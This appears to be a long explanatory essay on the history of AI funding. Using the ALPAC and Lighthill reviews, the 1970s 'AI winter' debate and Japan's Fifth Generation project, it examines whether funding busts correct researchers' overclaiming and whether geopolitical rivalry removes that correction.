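# Do funding busts correct errors in AI, and does geopolitical rivalry remove that correction?

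## What are funding busts, reality checks and strategic rivalry?

In 1984 the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in a panel discussion that inflated expectations of artificial intelligence (AI) might end in disaster and leave its researchers without money (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, *The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). He thought this unlikely, but something very like it happened within about five years.

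McDermott feared a *funding bust*, a sharp fall within a few years in the public or private money that a field receives, usually after the field has disappointed its funders. An *AI winter* is a period of low funding and low confidence in AI. Everyone accepts that one set in after the late 1980s, but historians disagree about whether there was an earlier one, often dated 1974 to 1980. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, denies that it happened.

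A *reality check* is any event that makes people give up a false claim, change the direction of their research or stop a failing project because of evidence. A legislature that cuts every budget in a recession may cause a bust, but this is not a reality check, since the cuts are not based on evidence about the research. A published test or a customer's complaint can be a reality check even if funding continues.

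*Strategic rivalry* is competition between states that see falling behind in a technology as a threat to their security or prosperity. The United States has viewed AI and computing as areas of strategic rivalry with the Soviet Union after 1957, with Japan in the early 1980s and with China now.

### The technology and its paymasters

For the field's first decades, most researchers pursued *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules written by people. An *expert system* is a symbolic program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Its builders interview the specialists, draft rules and run them on test cases. When the program errs, they trace its reasoning back to the rule that needs changing. Mycin, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections. A *neural network* is a program of simple connected units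 that learns the strengths of its connections from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most researchers abandoned an early version, the perceptron, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that it could not compute some simple functions (Senator 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). The approach came back decades later, and today's large language models descend from it.

AI's first funding was private and small. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The foundation's officers had doubts, but it granted $7,500. The National Research Council, in *Funding a Revolution* (1999), gives Bell Laboratories and IBM much of the credit for making the idea of AI respectable. But in an internal report around 1960, IBM staff strongly advised against broad support for AI.

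By then the armed forces were funding AI research. The Air Force, through its think tank RAND, funded the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw used to prove theorems of mathematical logic in 1956. The Navy funded the perceptron. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky started in 1957 with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" from a military-funded laboratory. AI was not unusual in this, since military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s.

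The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) brought AI funding to a larger scale. The Defense Department hastily formed it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for information processing, and from then until the 1990s it provided most of the nation's support for AI. The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified the spending by citing the needs of military command and control, but he gave researchers a great deal of freedom. Project MAC, a large computing programme at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA held no formal competition for such grants and required no particular product in return.

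So strategic rivalry created AI's main funder before the field had achieved much. The generous terms also had a drawback. Because laboratories owed ARPA no definite result, there was no agreed test of their work, and an official who lost patience with them could do little except shrink the contract. Communications of the ACM gives other reasons why the field was so vulnerable to its sponsors' changes of mood: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, their computers were expensive, and for decades they made almost nothing that a commercial buyer wanted. The laboratories depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that success was close.

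### The argument in four steps

Two common beliefs, one about busts and one about arms races, combine into a single argument:

1. Booms breed *overclaiming*, that is, promising more than a method can deliver in the time stated.
2. Busts correct the overclaiming.
3. Rivalry between states sustains funding regardless of results.
4. So rivalry removes the correction.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi states the second premise almost as a definition in *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), where he describes an AI winter as the stage when technology, business and the media "come to terms with what AI can or cannot really do". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, gives a current version of the third premise in *AI Arms Race 2.0*. It argues that the race with China has helped to make American AI firms "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail".

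Hans Moravec, a roboticist who lived through the first boom, recalled that researchers had promised ARPA too much and delivered much less, but felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more (quoted in Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). If booms generally work this way, promises should grow with funding, and modest applicants should lose to bold ones. Evidence that researchers overclaimed just as much in lean years would count against the idea that booms cause overclaiming. The order of events also partly counts against it, because some of the claims helped start the boom. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and Garvey credits this and similar predictions with winning ARPA's attention in the first place.

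Good evidence for the second premise would be a specific false claim that researchers or funders gave up after a cut, or a better method that they took up, for reasons they could state. Showing that money fell and the boasting stopped is not enough, because people who have lost their grants go quiet whether or not they were wrong. Evidence against the premise would include claims that nobody ever retracted, corrections that came before the cut, and cuts to work that later succeeded. Floridi's definition makes the premise true by stipulation, because it counts a period as a winter only if people came to terms with something. Defining winters by money and confidence alone leaves open whether the premise is true.

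The 1984 panel had already heard two objections to the idea that disappointment leads to a bust and that a bust makes funders more sensible. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built one of the most successful expert systems, doubted that disappointment would lead to a bust. He said people with false expectations "will simply become better informed" and keep paying. Roger Schank of Yale gave a reason to doubt that a bust would make funders more sensible. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and when those groups failed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense about AI. A bust that began this way would mislead funders. Senator lists three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, a slow deflation into realism, and "explosion", by which he means that the technology meets or exceeds expectations.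 A slow deflation would correct expectations without a bust, and after an explosion there would be no great error to correct.

A failing programme that keeps its budget is not enough to support the third premise, because programmes with no foreign competitor also keep theirs. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, said that government funding is hard to start but, once started, tends to continue for a time. Evidence for the premise would have to show that funding continued because of the rival, for instance through officials who knew that a project had missed its goals and cited the competitor as their reason to continue funding it. A deep cut in the middle of a rivalry would count against the premise. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, is quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* as saying it was an open secret in Washington: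 "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark is about getting money, and keeping it after a failure may be harder. Rivalry might also soften a fall in funding without preventing it. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a shift from civilian chatbots to military systems as a survival strategy for American firms, in which case the money would change its source and purpose.

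The conclusion, the fourth step, follows only if busts are the main way AI's errors get corrected. If tests, customers or competing laboratories expose false claims while the money flows, the second and third premises could both be true and the conclusion false. Conversely, rivalry might obstruct correction without increasing anyone's budget, if it makes critics look disloyal. The AI Now Institute reports something similar, saying that arms-race language lets firms present calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest.

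### Three jobs and two errors

A reality check can correct a claim, redirect research, or stop spending. A funding cut may do one of these but not another, and much of the confusion about busts comes from treating them as one thing.

The collapse of the expert-system market at the end of the 1980s corrected the claim that software could automate expertise. Companies that had bought the software found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it, according to a second column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Yet the collapse did not stop Cyc, the most ambitious project built on hand-written knowledge. Its leader, Doug Lenat, had estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of facts would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc passed to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules.

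DARPA's retreat from its Strategic Computing programme redirected research without correcting the programme's claims. The programme had promised Congress military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. When the results disappointed, DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet", as Roland and Shiman put it in their history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), and moved the effort to high-performance numerical computing. They did not have to explain in public which promises had been wrong.

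The third example is speech understanding, where funding stopped while the results were still in dispute. In 1971 ARPA began to pay $3 million a year for programs that could understand continuous speech. According to the National Research Council, its advisers proposed a target that left out much of the difficulty: a vocabulary of 1,000 words on one restricted subject, with few speakers and little background noise. Five years later Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon program, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, so the researchers and some DARPA managers could not agree on whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA closed it without the five-year follow-up that its founder had intended.

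That decision may also be an example of a *wrongful stop*, in which a funder ends work that would have succeeded. The opposite error, a *wrongful continuation*, is to keep funding work that will fail. The National Research Council traces the leading commercial dictation software of the late 1990s directly to work done under the cancelled speech programme, which supports calling the decision a wrongful stop. However, IBM and others kept investing, and DARPA itself returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, so the cancellation may only have delayed progress.

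A funder cannot minimise both errors at once. One who cuts at the first missed milestone will seldom fund a dead end but will kill some projects that would have succeeded slowly, and a patient one will do the reverse. Wrongful continuations are easier to see because they leave bills and broken promises, whereas a wrongful stop usually leaves no trace unless somebody else picks up the work, as IBM did with speech recognition. People who praise busts as healthy therefore tend to count the bad projects that ended and overlook the good ones. Rivalry gives more weight to wrongful stops, because a government that regards falling behind as dangerous has reason to fear them more and may sensibly tolerate a higher rate of failure to avoid them. Continued funding after a disappointment does not by itself show that the government has made a mistake.

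### Claims too bold and too cautious

The standard example of overclaiming comes from Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, he forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. He expected machines to match the problem-solving powers of the brain even sooner, and said he would be surprised if that took more than a decade.

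Simon distinguished what computers could do from how firms would use them, a caveat that his critics tend to leave out, as Langlois (2002) shows in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon reasoned that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, because they would use computers where the advantage was greatest. Langlois, an economist, thinks this part of Simon's essay has held up remarkably well. However, both 1970 and 1985 passed without the machines Simon had promised.

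A forecast that misses its deadline was an overclaim, but its goal may still be possible. Simon and Newell gave their chess prediction ten years, but it came true only in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The researchers of the 1960s needed to give up their timetable and their confidence in a particular set of methods, but a budget cut does not separate those from the goal itself.

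Claims can also err by being too cautious. In 1983 Elaine Rich published what became one of the two main AI textbooks, and in it she dismissed neural networks in two sentences. She wrote of attempts to build learning programs from a random network that "none of them have met with any degree of success". This was a fair summary of what had impressed her colleagues, but it was a badly wrong guide to what students could safely ignore, since neural networks revived the field in the 2010s. Busts are poorly suited to correcting this kind of error, because a funder who has just lost money on one extravagant promise is unlikely to want to fund an approach that the textbooks have dismissed.

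### Dates, 1966 to 1993

| Year | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The ALPAC committee reports unfavourably on machine translation; US funding for it dries up | Communications of the ACM |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert demonstrate the limits of perceptrons | Senator |
| 1969 | The Mansfield Amendment restricts the Defense Department to basic research of direct military use | National Research Council |
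| 1971 | ARPA starts its speech-understanding programme | National Research Council |
| 1973 | James Lighthill delivers a sceptical survey of AI to Britain's Science Research Council | National Research Council |
| 1976 | DARPA ends the speech programme after five years | National Research Council |
| 1981 | Japan announces its Fifth Generation computer project at a conference in Tokyo | Garvey |
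| 1983 | DARPA announces Strategic Computing, with a planned $1 billion over ten years | National Research Council |
| From 1983 | Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme join the competition | Garvey |
| 1984 | Drew McDermott warns of an "AI Winter" | McDermott and colleagues |
| 1987 | DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle at the end of the year | Communications of the ACM |
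| Late 1980s | The expert-systems boom collapses | Communications of the ACM |
| 1993 | Strategic Computing ends | Roland and Shiman |

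## Did the cuts of 1966 and 1973 correct mistaken claims about AI?

In November 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a critical review of machine translation, and federal funding for the subject largely stopped for about twenty years. In 1973 a British mathematician's survey of AI did similar damage to basic AI research in Britain. The two reviews were very different, though people often cite both as deserved corrections of early AI. The American committee took measurements and published its scales so that others could repeat the work. The British survey was one man's opinion of a field he did not work in, and the body that commissioned it had hinted at the direction it wanted.

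### What ALPAC measured

The agencies that commissioned the American review were also paying for the research. For about a decade the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had funded work on computer programs to translate foreign text, mainly Russian science, into English. In 1963 the foundation's director asked the academy for advice on behalf of all three. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who in 1969 would write an equally unfriendly letter about speech recognition. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and, as *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) notes, had become disillusioned with it.

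In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC held that an agency could support language research either as good science relevant to its mission or because it promised early savings, better performance or a solution to an operational need. Agencies had spent much of the translation money for practical reasons, so the committee judged the work as a practical service and compared it with what the agencies could already buy.

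The Air Force had a working machine translation system at its Foreign Technology Division, where people corrected the output before anyone used it, a step known as postediting. These translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting overheads or equipment. The division's own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that gave work to specialists at home, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The machine system was also slow. Its documents took 109 days on average and urgent ones 44, while the bureau promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came from postediting, production and queues, which a faster computer would have done little to shorten.

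Quality was harder to compare, because the government had no reliable way to measure it. John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, devised one. He took six English translations of a Russian book about machines and thought, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each sentence was on a nine-point scale, timing themselves with stopwatches. Then they read a careful translation of the same sentence and rated how much it added to what they had understood, so a high score meant the version being tested had lost much of the meaning. Eighteen readers of Russian did the same with the original text in place of the careful translation. Nobody rated more than one version of any sentence, and the raters did not know which versions came from a machine.

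The students gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73, although some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The six translations ranked in almost the same order on lost meaning and reading time. In a separate test by the American Institutes for Research, people who read raw machine output in physics scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than people who read a human translation. Postediting reduced the gap to 13 per cent.

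The committee was less careful elsewhere. It asked seven scientific editors to rank ten translations, five from the Air Force's machine system and five from the bureau. The bureau's ranked higher overall, but Carroll's statistical test could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. In the main text, the committee nevertheless called the bureau's translations superior and wondered why the Air Force was paying more for its own.

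ALPAC put ten years of government support for the research at $19,806,696, which later accounts usually round to $20 million. Hutchins thinks the true figure was nearer $12 million to $13 million, though he agrees that the return was poor. He objects to including $1.36 million for a linguistics group at the University of Pennsylvania, and smaller sums for a laboratory in Cambridge, England, for three conferences and for ALPAC itself. Those items total only about $1.6 million. The rest of his correction depends on an estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on computer equipment, which can't be checked from ALPAC's figures because the committee did not list who received that money. The government was spending about $13 million a year on translation of every kind, so a decade of research had cost about as much as one year of translation by Hutchins's figure, and about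 one and a half times as much by ALPAC's.

### Why a Cold War programme could end

The agencies wanted Soviet papers in English because the Soviet Union was a rival. If rivalry between states protects funding regardless of results, this programme should have survived.

It did not survive because the committee separated the need for translations from the need for machines that translate. The bureau had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The US Employment Service had some 500 translators looking for work and not one request in Washington for a full-time translator. The committee regarded it as decisive that no intelligence organisation it dealt with was asking for more money for human translation. Some witnesses said that there were too few analysts to read any more material. The committee concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation."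 It could not see why the government should spend heavily to mechanise a badly paid trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

ALPAC also knew that other countries were working on the problem. The bureau had published 173 issues of a series on foreign developments in machine translation and information processing. The committee cited the series to show the bureau's usefulness to researchers, not to warn that the United States might fall behind.

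One sentence in the report suggests that the decision could easily have gone the other way. The committee said its attitude might have been different "if there were some pressing need for machine translation, but we find none". An intelligence chief who testified that the country urgently needed faster Russian translation might have used the same evidence, including Carroll's scores, to argue for continuing. He might have been right, since a government in real need has good reason to fund research that is unlikely to succeed. ALPAC could check the claim of need because translation was a service with a price and the committee could write to its users. It wrote to 45 information centres that had earlier complained of too few translators. Of the nine that clearly confirmed the complaint, seven blamed a lack of authorised posts, which money for computer research would not fix. A claim that the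 country must not fall behind in some general ability to build intelligent machines would have been much harder to check.

### What the first cut corrected

Hutchins accepts that ALPAC was right to be sceptical, but he has several complaints about how it made its case. The most serious is about its use of a demonstration that Georgetown University and IBM gave in January 1954. ALPAC printed a dozen sentences from the demonstration beside recent output from four systems, and invited readers to notice that the older sentences were easier to read. But the 1954 program could handle only a small set of sentences its builders had chosen. The newer systems were translating an article on space biology without any preparation or additions to their dictionaries, and two of them were still experimental prototypes. The comparison shows, as ALPAC said, that the demonstration had misled people about how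 hard ordinary text would be, but not that the technology had gone backwards.

Hutchins also objects to ALPAC's handling of an experiment on postediting. Eight translators found postediting harder than ordinary translation, six about the same and eight easier, but in the main text the committee quoted at length from one who had hated it. The committee also considered only the needs of American officials and scientists who read Russian, ignoring commerce and every other language.

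The mistaken claim was that useful, fully automatic translation of general scientific text was close. Much of the evidence against it came before ALPAC published its report. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations and needed human editors to do it. Its funding ended in 1963. Projects at two other universities ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Victor Yngve, who ran the work at MIT, told Pierce that machine translation served no useful purpose without postediting and was probably uneconomical with it. The researchers' own failures had therefore begun the correction. ALPAC's measurements made it hard to dispute, and most of the loss of funding came afterwards.

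The cut went further than the evidence supported. ALPAC wanted research to "press forward undaunted" as science, and recommended funding both computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and practical aids for human translators. It reported that at a German military translation agency, translators without a computer-made glossary of the terms in their text needed on average 66 per cent more time than those with one. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, warned that the report, read alone, might lead agencies to stop supporting computational linguistics altogether. He passed on Pierce's estimate that four or five centres would together need $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

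The letter did little to soften the message. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had translation projects, and suggested that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. But for years, Hutchins recalls, people kept quiet about an interest in machine translation, and the public and other scientists concluded that the whole idea had failed. ALPAC had printed Yngve's opinion that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, so the new belief was wrong too, this time because it was too pessimistic. The United States lost some of its lead as a result, while research continued in Europe and Japan. Hutchins estimates that the US government took two decades to begin repairing the damage. Stopping the attempt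 to build a practical system quickly was reasonable, but letting the basic research decline with it looks like a wrongful stop.

### Lighthill's argument

Around 1970, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids, and claimed no expertise in AI. His papers show that he charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). The council published his survey with four commentaries in 1973 (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

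Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which included reading handwriting, translating languages and assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he equated with building robots, though he also put chess programs and general problem-solvers there. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in A and C but very little in B, and he thought that without B, AI was not a single subject.

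Lighthill held category A, advanced automation, to a demanding standard by comparing it with what conventional engineering had achieved in the same years. For example, an automatic landing system built with classical control methods could already land an airliner more safely than a pilot. On machine translation, the field's most notorious failure, he cited the US National Academy of Sciences' 1966 review and said that nothing since had shaken its conclusions.

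His general explanation for the disappointments was the *combinatorial explosion*. Suppose a program must rearrange some blocks and can make any of three moves at each step. There are 3 possible sequences of moves after one step, 9 after two and 27 after three. With *n* options at each step, there are *n* to the power *r* sequences after *r* steps.

| Steps | Sequences with 3 options | Sequences with 2 options |
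|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 206 trillion | about 1.1 billion |

A computer that checked a million sequences a second would take about an hour to finish the 20-step puzzle, but six and a half years to finish one with 30 steps. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about six steps further in the same time. Lighthill worried most about programs with a large store of knowledge, because the more a program knows, the more options it has to try at each step. Doubling the options at each step from three to six multiplies the number of 20-step sequences by about a million.

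The remedy is a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb. If a heuristic discards the least promising of three moves at every step, only two remain, and the 30-step search takes about 18 minutes. But it may sometimes discard the move that leads to the goal. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but objected that people had to supply them from their own experience of a particular problem, so each success stayed narrow. His best example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals from mass-spectrometer readings and did well because its builders had studied that subject closely. Programs meant to solve problems in general lacked such specialized knowledge.

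### The replies

In the same volume Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, thought that this was Lighthill's only serious argument against category B, and that researchers had understood the difficulty for years. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with very large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know. He proposed that B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. The list-processing languages used in all three categories had come almost entirely from this research.

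John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, made the same complaint more sharply. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main business, the study of problem-solving apart from any application or any animal. He also disputed Lighthill's claim that a chess program's intelligence lay in the formula people had written for it to score positions. Lighthill had missed what the field had learned from experiments, which was that programs usually went wrong by failing to look at a line of play at all, so the choice of which branches to search mattered more than the scoring.

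Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft engineering to the study of birds. AI was trying to develop the equivalent science, he said, and robots were its test equipment. He added that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, whose names appeared in the acknowledgements only because Lighthill had read their work.

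Lighthill's critics also saw faults in the field. McCarthy accused his colleagues of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He regretted that the inventors of two general schemes for intelligence had published predictions with dates and been wrong, and asked the next inventors to be more guarded. His correction was more exact than anything Lighthill offered, because he named the schemes and said what was wrong with the claims made for them. It came from one of the field's founders and did not require a funding cut.

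Lighthill correctly thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. But he expected AI to split into automation and brain science within 25 years, which did not happen. His categories could also have misled funders. He discussed neural networks mainly as theories of the nervous system, to be judged by how well they fitted biology, but they later transformed automation, which he had put in a separate category, A.

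### A verdict on one laboratory?

Two of the commentators largely agreed with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought "artificial intelligence" was a poor label for a mixed group of activities and should be forgotten as soon as possible. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to studying the mind, thought AI's main scientific value was what it revealed about human thought. He was also Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, and the two were not getting on.

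Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes a department in trouble by the early 1970s. Richard Gregory, who had come to Edinburgh with Longuet-Higgins in 1967 and had done much of the administration, left in 1970. Those who stayed quarrelled over who should take on his duties and who could use the computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. Meanwhile, Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking the Science Research Council to help them buy expensive American machines. So the council was dealing with a difficult laboratory as well as requests for equipment it did not want to pay for.

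Agar concluded from the archives that the council gave a "preliminary steer" to a report that looked independent. The historian Thomas Haigh, who wrote the Communications of the ACM column denying that there was a first AI winter, goes further, stating that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's money. A steer need not have gone that far, and it does not make Lighthill insincere. Agar also shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. A council that wants a critical report has little need to dictate one if it picks a reviewer whose principles already favor that conclusion.

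Lighthill's own account nine years later suggests that the laboratory was close to the centre of the matter. In November 1982 he told the council's new chairman, John Kingman, that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his record, so this does not prove what he had intended in 1972, but he counted Michie's loss of his central role as a success.

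The published survey is a poor test of evidence for other reasons too. Lighthill called it a "highly personal" view reached in two months. Before publication he removed all his specific comments on British research, so readers could not tell which projects he thought had failed or why. Michie implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robots. ALPAC's scales would have given a good machine translation a good score, but it is hard to say what result from Edinburgh could have changed Lighthill's mind, because he had defined category B as work with no clear purpose of its own. His arguments about search deserved an answer, but the decision to cut one kind of research seems to have depended at least as much on money and personalities as on those arguments.

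### A cut with political causes

American AI came under a different kind of pressure in these years. During the Vietnam War, many people in Congress and the universities feared that the armed forces had too much power over academic research. Congress responded with the Mansfield Amendment, which tied defence research to military needs. The National Research Council dates it to 1969. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1973 law that explicitly prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs.

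The date matters for working out causes. If the restriction dates from 1969, it did not stop ARPA from starting its expensive speech-understanding programme two years later, so any reduction in AI funding must have come from how officials applied it over time. If the law that mattered came in 1973, it arrived in the same year that the council published Lighthill's survey, and their effects are hard to separate.

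On either date, Congress's motive had nothing to do with AI's performance. It restricted physics and linguistics on the same terms, and an AI project that had kept every promise could still have lost its grant for lack of a military use. The cut therefore did not test claims about AI. It may even have encouraged overclaiming, because a researcher who had once asked for money to study problem-solving now had to describe something the armed forces could use. Haigh reports that DARPA wanted more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its funding, while the National Science Foundation took over more of the basic research.

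### Was there a first AI winter?

Popular histories join these events into the "first AI winter", in which Lighthill's survey ended British support and made funders elsewhere ask harder questions. Haigh thinks this story owes more to online summaries than to scholarship. He first tested it against the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst five years of the winter. Its growth rose from about 19 per cent a year before 1973 to roughly 23 per cent a year afterwards. The ACM itself grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, and by the end one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became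 steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

These figures are strong evidence against a general loss of interest, but much weaker evidence about funding. Joining SIGART cost little compared with running a laboratory, and its members included people from other fields who only thought that AI might be useful to them, so membership could grow even while laboratories lost contracts. Most of ARPA's AI money had gone to MIT and Stanford, and later to Carnegie Mellon as well. A few hundred researchers there could have had several lean years without noticeably changing a membership of 3,500. Haigh acknowledges this when he writes that people at the "highly visible sites" were perhaps suffering. He adds that they were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so later accounts may have treated their bad years as the whole field's. Only the laboratories'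 annual budgets could show how bad those years were.

The membership figures rule out the idea that the whole field learned from a funding bust in the 1970s, because most of the people who took up AI in those years had never held an ARPA contract.

Britain did have an AI winter, at least in basic research. Bushell writes that funding for basic research dried up quickly after the survey, and Longuet-Higgins left Edinburgh for Sussex in 1974. The council attempted nothing large again until 1982, when its plans fed into the Alvey programme. In October of that year Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, reviewed British AI for the council with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. Agar records that they recommended, among other things, a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

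## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project set off, and how was it judged?

When Britain's research council turned back to AI in 1982, much of the pressure on it came from Japan. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had invited foreign scientists to a conference and described a new kind of computer, built for reasoning instead of arithmetic, that it planned to develop over ten years. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began the following spring. Alarmed, governments and companies in Britain, Europe and the United States launched their own programmes before the Japanese had built anything, and each cost more per year than the Japanese project.

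### What MITI planned

The project was called the Fifth Generation because it was meant to follow four generations of hardware, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and the very densely packed chips of the early 1980s. MITI's committees held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 before they settled on a fifth. This account comes from Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, whose summary Kahaner (1993) reproduced for American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Japan had caught up in computing by following foreign designs, and the ministry now wanted to contribute original science. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro visited in 1982 and, as he recalled ten years later, noted at the time that the project was also meant to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other people's knowledge (Shapiro, 1992).

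The design was based on *logic programming*, in which the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of steps, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cora's, and the rule is that the parent of a person's parent is that person's grandparent. To find Cora's grandparent, the computer applies the rule, looks for a parent of Cora and finds Ben, then looks for a parent of Ben and finds Ann. If Cora has two known parents, two processors can search for their parents at the same time, which is why logic programming seemed to suit computers with many processors. Engineers rated such machines in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one use of a rule.

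MITI set specific hardware targets. By the end of the project it wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. The single-processor machine planned for the end of 1983 would make only 30,000, according to Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. The project's other goals were much vaguer. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired its main committee, wrote that the intelligence of these systems "will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". No inference rate would guarantee that, and the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described would use up most of any gain in speed.

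The ministry gave the work to a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which borrowed about forty young engineers from Japanese manufacturers. They started with Prolog, the best-known logic language, but it had no way to express several processes running side by side. Prolog tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries the next. Kazunori Ueda, a member of ICOT, therefore designed a language in which each rule carries a test, or guard. When a guard succeeds, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives, so many processes can run in parallel without undoing each other's work. However, the language no longer searched all the possibilities by itself, which had been much of the attraction of logic programming. ICOT built its hardware, operating system and applications around a version of this language called KL1.

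### What it cost

Furukawa's summary gives the spending by stage.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Billion yen | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic technologies | 1982–84 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Subsystems | 1985–88 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Prototype | 1989–91 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Evaluation and improvement | 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The Fifth Generation project cost between 54 and 55 billion yen, all of it from MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives 54.15 billion. Some later accounts put it just under 57 billion, probably because they include a two-year follow-on project. The dollar figures differ much more because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project. Ishikawa's figure of $416.54 million assumes 130 yen to the dollar, close to the rate in 1992. The $320 million often given with the larger yen total implies a rate of about 178. At the 1982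 rate of about 250 yen, the whole project would have cost about $217 million.

The project was small by any of these figures. IBM alone spent about 370 billion yen on research in 1982, nearly seven times what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation in eleven years. Japanese makers of electronics and communications equipment spent about 2,150 billion yen on research and development in 1990, and ICOT's budget at its height was about a third of one per cent of that. The National Academies reported that ICOT had just over 100 researchers and $40 million a year in the late 1980s.

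### How the project looked from America

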